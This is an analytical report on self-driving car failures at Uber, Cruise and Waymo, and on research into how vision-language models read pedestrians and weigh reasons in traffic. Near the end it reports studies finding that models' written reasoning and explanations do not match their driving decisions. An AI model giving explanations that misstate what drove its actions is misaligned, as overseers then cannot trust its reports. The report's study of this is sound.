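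Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. With the emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favoured Volvo's system. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, ran a physical test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

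Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, applied the tracking and tracing conditions to this crash. They concluded that the car and its operator together failed the tracking condition, since people's reasons called for braking and the car did not brake. They also doubted that the operator met the tracing condition, because she could not be expected to monitor the car as closely as the role demanded. They relied on an early account in which the software had dismissed Herzberg as an anomaly. According to the final report, the software kept tracking her until the impact but repeatedly changed how it classified her.

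The final report also strengthens their point about tracing. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians, and Uber trained them for this with motorised dummies on a closed course. Yet its software had no provision for jaywalkers, and the company relied on the operator in an emergency without warning her that one had begun.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour and with two people in each car. By then its software kept an object's history when the object's label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked hard without delay even if braking would only make a collision less severe. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another company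 in the field.

### San Francisco: the first impacts

Cruise (2024) published the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on the San Francisco accident and attached a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise had commissioned both. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted, so its conclusions in Cruise's favour call for some caution.

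At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light at Market Street. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had.

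Until the Nissan hit the woman, Cruise's software had correctly detected, labelled and tracked both. Its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But when planning the car's movements, the software checked only whether either would enter the car's path, not what might happen if they hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the car sped up slightly, from 17.6 to 19.1 miles per hour, and braked only a quarter of a second before reaching her. Again the software had failed to interpret what it had detected, because it did not infer from its correct forecasts that the woman and the Nissan might collide.

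Exponent thinks that a human driver would probably have hit her too. It estimates that a driver needs two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, and only 2.9 were available after the Nissan hit her. That estimate is reasonable for a driver who noticed nothing before the impact. But the woman had stopped in front of the Nissan about 1.8 seconds earlier. A careful driver who saw her there, with the Nissan approaching without slowing, might already have eased off, though many people would have assumed that it was about to brake. Exponent itself names the software's lack of anticipation as a contributing factor.

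### The pull-over

After a collision, Cruise's software selected a response based on what the car had hit and where. For a side impact, the car was to stop in the outermost lane, driving on to reach it if necessary. The correct response to a frontal impact with the woman would have been an emergency stop.

The software used its most recent track of the object to work out where the impact had been. The woman was lying face down in front of the car, largely hidden from the lidar sensors that supplied the tracking data. They could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

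By then the left front wheel had run over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her and stood still for less than a tenth of a second. It was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it, but the stored map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position. The car moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

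Her feet and lower legs were in view of a camera on the car's left side throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected her legs but never labelled or tracked them. Her body was resisting the car's movement, which caused the traction control to come on. Two seconds later, the left rear wheel was turning differently enough from the others for the software to register a fault. This triggered an immediate stop, a safeguard against failing equipment that would not have ended the dragging if the wheels had kept turning evenly.

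Several kinds of error combined here. The lidar's poor view of the woman was a failure of detection, which different sensors or better use of the cameras might fix. But a clearer view alone would not have been enough, because the software detected her legs but did not connect them with the person the car had just hit. Cruise's collision rules also contributed. According to Exponent, they treated every object other than a motor vehicle or something similarly large as a vulnerable road user, the industry's term for people outside vehicles. The software was therefore already treating the object as a person when the car drove off. In effect, the rules for a side impact gave clearing the lane priority over staying still until somebody had checked where that person was.

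A human driver would have needed much less information. Anyone who had felt the impact and could no longer see the woman who had just landed in front of the bonnet would have suspected that she was underneath. Exponent concludes that an alert driver would not have driven on without investigating. The driver of the Nissan did flee, but had probably noticed hitting someone.

Cruise also had remote assistance staff who received the first report of any accident. Notes from the company's internal review, cited by Quinn Emanuel, record one of them describing bumps that "you could see and hear" and another recalling that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them, and Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw. The car began moving again less than two seconds after the impact, so remote staff had very little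 time to understand the scene and intervene.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said one of the DMV's reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators, but found that staff had relied on a video to convey the facts and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its employees. General Motors stopped funding the driverless taxi business in December 2024.

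### A safe stop depends on the scene

Cruise had introduced the pull-over so that a car could reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic. This is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a live lane may cause another collision or block an ambulance. But the Cruise car had already stopped in an acceptable lane when it drove on to find a better place. Whether moving was safer than staying still depended on whether anyone was under the car, and the software had missed that someone was.

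Engineers usually think of the minimal risk condition as the fallback for when the rest of the system can no longer handle a situation. In San Francisco, it relied on the same perception that had just failed. The software had lost reliable track of the woman as she fell off the Nissan, which contributed to the car braking late and misclassifying the collision as a side impact. A fallback that depends on the same perception is least reliable in confused scenes, where a car is most likely to need it.

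A simpler rule would have worked better: after any contact with a possible person, the car stays still until a human has looked at the scene. The car would have to detect the contact but not interpret it. This rule would have prevented the dragging, though cars would sometimes block lanes after minor bumps. It would also keep a car stopped on a railway crossing or beside a fire, and each exception that designers add for such cases requires the software to recognise another fact about the scene.

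### Design choices or lasting limits

There is a good case that both crashes came from design choices that better engineering can remove. Uber tested its September 2018 software in a simulation of the Tempe crash. The new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, and avoided the collision. This was the company's own test, and because the software had changed in several ways, it does not show which correction was decisive. Still, none of the corrections required a scientific advance. A pedestrian in the middle of the block was also foreseeable. Brick paving on the central reservation looked like a footpath leading to the road, and the city counted 66 pedestrians along that stretch one day in June, although a nearby concert had probably raised the number. In San Francisco,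 engineers could likewise correct the wrongly labelled map and the rule about side impacts once they knew of these faults.

Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed the one-second pause, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, so that result may not hold at higher speeds. A faster car has to start braking at a greater distance, on weaker evidence, so some trade-off between braking unnecessarily and braking too late will remain however good the sensors become.

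The San Francisco collision is the main evidence for a lasting limit. Cruise's software predicted movement with a trained neural network, and by the company's count its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. The software labelled the woman correctly, which Uber's never did with Herzberg. But its designers had apparently not planned for another car throwing a person into its path and that person ending up beneath it. Engineers can add that sequence to their simulations, but doing so will not cover a motorcyclist who slides under the car from behind, or a child who crawls there after a ball. An open environment produces an endless number of such cases, and the corrections tend to come after somebody has been hurt.

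This argument counts against software that depends on its designers to foresee each situation, but it is weaker against machines in general. People do not need a list of the ways someone can end up under a car to know that a person who was in front of the bonnet a second ago, and is no longer visible, must still be close by. Software can represent this too, for instance by treating a person's last known position as occupied until the sensors show that it is empty. Tempe therefore looks like a set of avoidable choices. San Francisco is harder to classify. Its particular faults were correctable, but the need to interpret an unfamiliar scene before moving was not unique to that design.

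## Schoolchildren and driverless taxis: stopped buses in Austin and a school street in Santa Monica

On American roads, other drivers must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights flash and a stop sign extends from its side. In 2025 Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and continued to do so after the company updated the software. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi also hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California.

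### What the signal on a bus stands for

A child who gets off a school bus and crosses in front of it is hidden from passing drivers until she steps past the bumper. A driver who waited until then to brake might not be able to stop. The bus's lights and stop arm warn that a child may be there, so drivers have to obey them even when the road looks empty.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, points out that a stop sign on a school bus means something different from one on a post. At an ordinary stop sign, a driver stops and then goes when the way is clear, but a driver stopped for a school bus has to wait until the sign folds away, even if the road is clear. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport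 for the Austin school district, said that Waymo's cars treated the bus like an ordinary stop sign, and that some did not even stop first.

A car can store the position of an ordinary stop sign on its map, but the sign on a school bus appears wherever children get on and off. Blad (2026) explains in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that every state requires traffic in both directions to stop for a school bus on a two-lane road without a median. State laws differ for four-lane roads and roads with a median, so software that behaves lawfully in one city may break the law in another.

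### From the Atlanta video to the recall query

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later opened an inquiry. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car first stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down the full length of its left side. It passed near children who were getting off, and then the extended stop arm.

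Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible, in a statement quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* That may explain why the car set off, but not why it kept going, since its route then took it past the stop arm.

NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a local television station aired video of the incident that month. NHTSA opened its inquiry on 17 October. The agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

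Most of the known cases come from Austin, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. In Atlanta, according to Koopman, the reports depended on observers seeing a violation happen, so the difference between the cities may partly reflect how closely people were watching. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the Austin district to Waymo dated 20 November, counts 19 violations since the school year began, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

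Five of the 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo told the district in writing that software updates were in place. But Waymo installed the update in stages and did not finish until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, covers 3,067 vehicles. The recall took no cars off the road, because Waymo regarded its November update as the remedy. The report traces the fault to a feature that kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. The November update made waiting for the bus take priority over getting out of its way.

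On this account, the cars detected the buses and often stopped for them, but then misjudged what the bus was about to do. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, replies that a bus with its door open and its lights flashing is not about to move, so a car has no reason to make way for it. He also finds that the explanation does not match the videos, many of which show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed down. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in that city since May, three months before the release that Waymo blames. If the first case did happen in May, the cars had at least one other fault.

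Violations continued after the update. Published totals for Austin differ mainly because they stop at different dates:

- 19 on 20 November 2025, in the district's letter.
- 20 on 1 December, in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).
- At least 22 after a video from 19 December, in The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026).
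- 24 in mid-January 2026, in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026), which dates the latest four to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

Blad's article of 29 January gives 23, which is probably an older figure. The total therefore rose by five in the eight weeks after the letter, compared with 19 in roughly the first 13 weeks of the school year. Because the eight weeks included the winter holidays, the rate per school week fell by less than the rate per calendar week.

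In early December the district had lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. Waymo described its work with the district as collecting data on light patterns and conditions. That suggests its engineers thought the cars might also have trouble recognising the signals, a problem the recall report does not mention. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed the test.

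The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. It can recommend changes but not order them, and Koopman expects its final report to take one to two years.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. NHTSA must have counted incidents after January or outside Austin, because 19 of the 24 violations in Austin's January tally were already on record by 20 November. The finding does not give a rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency's filing keeps the total confidential, and far more time had passed since the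 update than between the August release and the update.

Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. In Austin, where every bus has cameras, the lack of citations is fairly good evidence of progress. But the period includes the summer holidays, and a city without cameras on its buses would issue few citations regardless of how the cars behaved.

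### Remote assistance on 12 January

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up pupils on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The road has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no median. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reconstructs what happened from video.

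An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the message "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle went by in the lane to its right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

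Stopping the car and requesting remote help was a sensible response to the software's uncertainty, but the assistant who was supposed to make up for the car's limits gave the wrong answer. Unlike Cruise's remote staff in San Francisco, the assistant had time to look, because the car was stopped and could have waited. The NTSB has not yet said what the assistant could see or why the answer was wrong. The assistant may have seen other vehicles driving past and thought the signals were off, but that is a guess.

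An assistant who wrongly says that the signals are inactive may send the taxi into the path of a child, whereas the opposite mistake delays the taxi by a minute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's software puts the chance of active signals at 50%, and that assistants answer correctly 95% of the time. A car that always drove on after a "No" would pass a bus with active signals in 1 of every 20 such cases. A safer design could require a second assistant to agree, or keep the car waiting while its own cameras still detected flashing lights.

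NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, had already asked Waymo what part remote assistance played at stopped buses and what criteria the software or the remote assistant used to decide that a car could proceed. The incident happened eight days before Waymo's answers were due.

### How often people pass stopped buses

The other five vehicles on East Oltorf Street broke the same rule, four of them before the Waymo car did. Human drivers often break it. Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million violations a year nationwide, and the Austin district had issued more than 7,000 citations by mid-January. Waymo told a local news station that its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week and did better than human drivers.

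Koopman, by contrast, roughly calculates that Waymo's record may be ten times worse than that of human drivers. He puts Waymo's Austin fleet at 200 cars, so 24 violations come to 12 for every 100 cars. He estimates about 1% for human drivers, in an area with some 700,000 residents and about two cars per household. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because a taxi is on the road for much of the day while a private car is mostly parked, so each taxi probably meets many more buses. If it met ten times as many, the gap would disappear.

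The better measure is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered one. Without that number and a similar one for human drivers, nobody can check Waymo's claim or Koopman's.

Another difference, according to Austin's police, is that people seem to learn from a citation. About 98% of those who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. But if only about 1% of drivers receive a citation, nearly everyone would avoid a second one even if the first had taught them nothing. The district's yearly totals are better evidence, because they fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 before it installed the cameras to a little over 7,000 afterwards. In principle, a company can correct its whole fleet at once, which no traffic court can do with human drivers. But a new fault can also reach every car at once,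 as happened with the release of 20 August.

That release also weakens an argument Waymo often makes. Asked about the buses, the company said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Koopman objects that the cars drove most of the miles behind that figure with earlier versions of the software, so the record could not reveal a fault that a new version had just introduced. He proposes instead that a driverless taxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation. One of his readers asked whether worse behaviour in a few rare cases would be worth accepting in return for many fewer deaths overall. It might be if the company had to choose between them, but a car can wait for a school bus without becoming less safe elsewhere.

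### The collision in Santa Monica

The girl in Santa Monica came out from between two cars, with no flashing lights to warn of her. At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school, turned left onto 24th Street and drove north. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), also preliminary, describes five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane at the school's corner. The girl got out of the last one, went round towards its front and quickly crossed the road behind a large Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked, but hit her with the right side of its front. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

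Waymo said that its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard, cutting the car's speed to under 6 miles per hour before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. The NTSB confirmed the 17 miles per hour and the braking but gave no speed at impact. If Waymo's figures are right, a car driven by a human would have had more than five times as much energy at impact, because energy rises with the square of speed.

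The comparison begins when the girl came into view, with both drivers already doing 17 miles per hour, so it measures how fast each could react but not whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes that the car struck her near a school during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" under those conditions.

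Waymo's figures suggest that a slightly lower speed would have prevented the collision. A car that brakes at a steady rate *a* over a distance *d* slows from speed *u* to speed *v*, where *v*² = *u*² − 2*ad*. For the Waymo car, *u* was 17 miles per hour and *v* was at most 6, so 2*ad* was at least 289 − 36, or 253. For a car starting at 15 miles per hour, *u*² is 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it reached her. The slower car would also have covered less ground during any delay before the brakes took effect, leaving it more room to stop. The human driver in Waymo's model would probably still have hit her from 15 miles per hour, but at less than 12.

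The Waymo car hit her about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-per-hour zone, where the limit rises to 25. At 17 miles per hour, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The Waymo car was well within the limit where it hit her, but there was still reason to go slowly, because parents were letting children out of a queue that stretched beyond the 15-mile-per-hour zone.

The children and the guard were therefore a reason to slow down before anyone stepped into the road. The car was going 8 miles per hour below the limit, perhaps because it was already responding to them, or perhaps because it was still speeding up after the turn. The published accounts do not show whether the software failed to treat the children and the guard as signs that another child might be behind the parked cars, or did so but gave those signs too little weight.

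### Staying off the road at school hours

In its letter of 20 November, the Austin district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had completed more thorough updates and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent updates had made the cars safe enough. The district repeated the request in January, after four more violations since the recall.

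Operational design domains commonly include restrictions by time of day, and a car needs only a clock to follow this one. A rule to keep away from buses with active signals would require the software to recognise those signals, which it had trouble doing. The district's hours would have prevented the incident on East Oltorf Street, and the same hours in Santa Monica would have kept the Waymo car away from the school at 8:30.

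The suspension would have been a considerable disruption, because the two periods add up to just over eight hours a day and include both rush hours. Many passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, some of whom also pass stopped buses. If Waymo's cars are safer overall, the suspension could have led to more injuries elsewhere in the city. It also would not have covered school buses running at other times, such as one bringing a class back from a museum at noon, which would still meet taxis with the same software.

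Koopman suggests narrower limits. Waymo could use the schedules that school districts publish to avoid stops when buses are due, or it could use the bus-tracking app that Austin has had since 2016. It could put safety drivers in cars that operate near school buses. Or its cars could treat every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off, whatever its lights were doing. The software would then need to recognise a school bus but not read its signals, though a taxi would sometimes wait behind an empty parked bus.

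## Experiments on reading road users and weighing reasons in traffic

In a controlled test, researchers can show a model many scenes, or change one fact and keep the rest the same, while accident investigators have one scene and whatever the car recorded. Much of the controlled testing in 2025 and 2026 concerns vision-language models.

### Gestures

*Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) cites an estimate that pedestrians signal to drivers in only 2.7% of crossings. But some signals matter a great deal. A police officer's hand signal can override traffic lights and road signs (*RSC-GestureNet*, 2026), and a car that misses a command to stop may drive into a junction the officer has closed.

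Bossen and colleagues filmed one actor making eight gestures, such as "stop", "reverse" and "follow", in front of a white wall. Three models, VideoLLaMA2, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2, chose among nine labels. Their F1 scores, which combine how often a label is right with how many of the true cases it identifies, ranged from 0.14 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Licensed drivers set a baseline of 0.70, so even people found some gestures ambiguous or the labels too coarse.

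The actor stood one or two metres from the camera with no traffic, rain or other people around, which made the task easier than it would be on a street. But the models saw only eight frames at a time, about a quarter of a second if the frames were consecutive, and some gestures last up to five seconds. Bossen and colleagues tested only models that could run inside a car without an internet connection, so the scores are good evidence about small models of that time but weak evidence about the strongest models now. In an informal trial with a photograph of a man raising an arm to stop a car, VideoLLaMA2 described the gesture as resembling "a farting sound or action". The larger ChatGPT-4o suggested that he might be trying to stop something, but it also reported that a girl with her arms at her sides was waving or pointing.

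A single score for gestures also mixes two abilities, recognizing the gesture and choosing a safe action. A model may correctly call a raised palm "stop" and still choose to creep forward, or it may misread the palm and stop out of general caution. *SafeGesture* (2026) scores the two separately. It gives the model a picture of a hand and a description of the situation, and the model names the gesture before choosing an action. This helps to locate the failure, but a still picture cannot show whether a raised palm is part of a wave. Choosing the right action from a photograph also doesn't show that the model could choose it before the car reaches the junction.

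### Whether someone is about to cross

*Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) notes that most methods for predicting whether a pedestrian will cross rely on what an observer can see from outside, such as her path and posture. Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, gave vision-language models more context. Using three existing collections of street recordings, they put the images, physical cues and the car's own movement into a structured prompt. Adding the car's speed, its changes over time and wording that drew attention to timing raised accuracy by up to 19.8%. Automatically optimised prompts added another 12.5%. The researchers report that their models did better than conventional vision-based ones.

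The car's speed is a sensible clue to whether a pedestrian will cross, since people are more likely to step out in front of a car that is slowing down. But the cars in recordings of this kind had human drivers, and a driver who expects someone to cross will often brake. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the driver's prediction, which affects the car's speed. A driverless car would not have that help, because it has to make the prediction before it decides to slow down. Researchers could check this by changing only the recorded speed and keeping the pedestrian's behaviour the same.

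Accuracy also gives a correct answer the same weight whether the pedestrian is one second from the kerb or four, although the earlier answer is far more useful to a car.

### Rare scenes

Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) is one of several collections of unusual road scenes. It has 4,021 segments, about 12 hours, of situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. A model plans a path from camera images, and its score depends on how closely the path matches those that human raters preferred. This is fairer than comparing the path with what the recorded driver did, because there is often more than one good way round an obstacle. However, the raters do not perform the task themselves, so the score does not show how an ordinary driver would have done. The people in the recording also do not react to the path that the model proposes.

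*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) takes its title from its main finding. It uses multi-camera video of 1,000 nine-second scenarios, 400 of them for testing. The models have to reason in words before planning a path, but if the path does not follow from the reasoning, a model could correctly write that the road ahead is closed and still plan to drive through the closure. The scenarios include accidents and roadworks, but also night driving, lane changes and overtaking, which are rare only compared with driving straight on. A good overall score could therefore hide poor results on the most unusual scenarios.

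Researchers' methods for finding rare scenes can also leave out some of the most important ones. *nuReasoning* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to search driving logs for valuable clips, and instructed it to count a clip only if something unusual had clearly changed the car's behaviour, for example by making it brake, wait or swerve. This rule removes many harmless curiosities, but it also means the collection consists mostly of things the recorded driver noticed. The rule would exclude a clip of a car driving past a stopped school bus without slowing down, as some of Waymo's cars in Austin appear to have done.

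### GPT-4.1 behind a cyclist

Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have used a case from a video of a Tesla in several studies. A car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road where a double solid line forbids overtaking, and the opposite lane is empty. Staying behind is legal, but it delays the passenger and can make the cyclist uneasy.

Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, tested GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it on this case. Each model received an image from a driving simulator, with speeds and distances as text, and had to decide whether to overtake the cyclist. Without further guidance, every model stayed behind in all 30 runs. The researchers then added 13 kinds of reason to the prompt, including safety, legality, efficiency, comfort and fairness, and told the models that avoiding physical harm always came first. GPT-4.1 then overtook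 in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when also told to reason step by step or to compare the two options. The smallest model never overtook in more than 11 runs. Most experts had recommended overtaking here, so the researchers count the change as closer agreement with human judgement.

The list of reasons made a difference, but it always contained all 13, so the experiment cannot show which ones mattered. A list of the same length with irrelevant content would have been a useful comparison.

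The researchers next varied the scene and the length of the answer. The table gives the share of 30 runs in which GPT-4.1 overtook when told to compare the options, and its average response time. The first row repeats the original scene.

| Scene | Answer of any length | Answer of a few sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 77% (16.6 seconds) | 97% (4.5 seconds) |
| Oncoming car, 8.5 seconds from collision | 93% (19.6 seconds) | 0% (5.6 seconds) |
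| Car behind, nothing oncoming | 40% (17.6 seconds) | 3% (4.4 seconds) |

With long answers, the model overtook more often when a car was coming towards it than when the road was empty. Suryana and colleagues treat the 93% as strong agreement with the experts, but the experts had watched a video in which the opposite lane was empty. Asking for a few sentences made the model go from nearly always overtaking in front of an oncoming car to never doing so, even though the length of an explanation is not a reason for or against passing a cyclist.

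A larger experiment kept the oncoming car in the picture and varied five factors. Increasing the time to collision from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds multiplied the odds of overtaking by about 20, which is the right direction. A car waiting behind raised the odds almost fourfold, though in the table a car behind is associated with less overtaking. A passenger in a hurry cut the odds by more than half, and the time already spent behind the cyclist had no significant effect. Answer length again had the largest effect, with a request for a short answer dividing the odds by about 65.

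The researchers also checked 360 of the model's explanations. All of them included the fact that crossing the line was illegal, whatever the model had decided, so finding a reason in an explanation is poor evidence that the reason affected the decision.

This experiment mostly tests how a model weighs facts rather than whether it can find them. The car behind and the hurried passenger appeared only in the text, because neither is visible from the dashboard. Cost and limited access kept newer models such as GPT-5.2 out of the study, so its figures may not hold for them.

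### Whose reasons count, and how they become numbers

The 13 kinds of reason came from interviews in which Suryana, Calvert and colleagues asked 18 specialists, 12 from academia and 6 from industry, what an automated vehicle should consider (*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, 2025). The specialists consistently put safety first and were more flexible about traffic rules. Another version of the study, *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), reports that only one specialist explicitly said the car should follow the cyclist. The specialists were chosen for their expertise, so their views may differ from those of cyclists or of voters who support the traffic law.

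A second line of work at Delft uses formulas instead of a language model. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, reduce the case to three people with one concern each. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants to ride safely and comfortably. Formulas turn each concern into a score from 0 to 1 at every moment:

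- The policymaker's score is 1 while the car is in its own lane and falls as it moves further across the centre line.
- The driver's score is 1 until the car has spent too long close behind the cyclist, and then falls.
- The cyclist's score falls when the car comes too close and when it stays close for too long.

The interview study defined reasons as facts that justify an action, following Veluwenkamp. The formulas instead derive reasons from what three people want. This makes the reasons easier to calculate but leaves out everyone else, such as an oncoming motorcyclist.

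Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, brings these studies together and gives limits drawn from research on drivers and cyclists. The driver tolerates 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist, and the cyclist tolerates 5 seconds with the car within 8 metres. After *t* seconds of close following, where *t* is more than 10, the driver's score is *e* to the power −0.2(*t* − 10), which is 0.37 at 15 seconds.

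In one simulation, a car with an ordinary planner stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. By then the driver's score had fallen to zero. A second car monitored the scores and looked for a new path when one dropped below 0.7. It overtook and arrived after 18 seconds. A low score only triggered the search for a new path, but the planner could then relax the ban on crossing the line, so the driver's impatience and the cyclist's discomfort both pushed it towards overtaking.

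To compare whole paths, Suryana and colleagues average each person's score over the path and combine the averages:

*S* = *B* × (*w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + *w*₃*S*₃)

The weights *w* add up to 1 and set how much each person counts. *B* is a balance factor that lowers the total when the weights are unequal. The researchers scored four paths: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

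The winning path was therefore the pass that came closest to the cyclist, although the specialists had put safety first. The formulas allow this because one person's gain can make up for another's loss, and because averaging over the path reduces the effect of brief dangers. With the 8-metre limit, the distance part of the cyclist's score is still 0.20 in a collision, when the distance is zero. If that lasted for one second of an otherwise perfect 18-second path, the cyclist's average would be 0.96. The score alone would not rule out such a path, so the planner's separate collision check has to do so.

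The formulas also penalise breaking the law only lightly. Driving down the middle of a 3.5-metre oncoming lane gives the policymaker a score of 0.70, which counts as a smaller loss than making the driver wait 15 seconds. Suryana acknowledges that a police officer might regard crossing the line as simply illegal, not as a matter of degree.

### A small change in the weights

Suppose the car is choosing between overtaking and staying behind, and the table below shows the three people's average scores. All the numbers are invented, and the totals leave out the balance factor.

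| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

With equal weights, the car overtakes. If the policymaker's weight rises to 0.6, it stays behind. When the driver and cyclist share the remaining weight equally, the car crosses the line at a policymaker's weight of 0.47 but obeys the law at 0.48. Suryana found similar jumps in the simulation and concludes that designers need to set the weights carefully.

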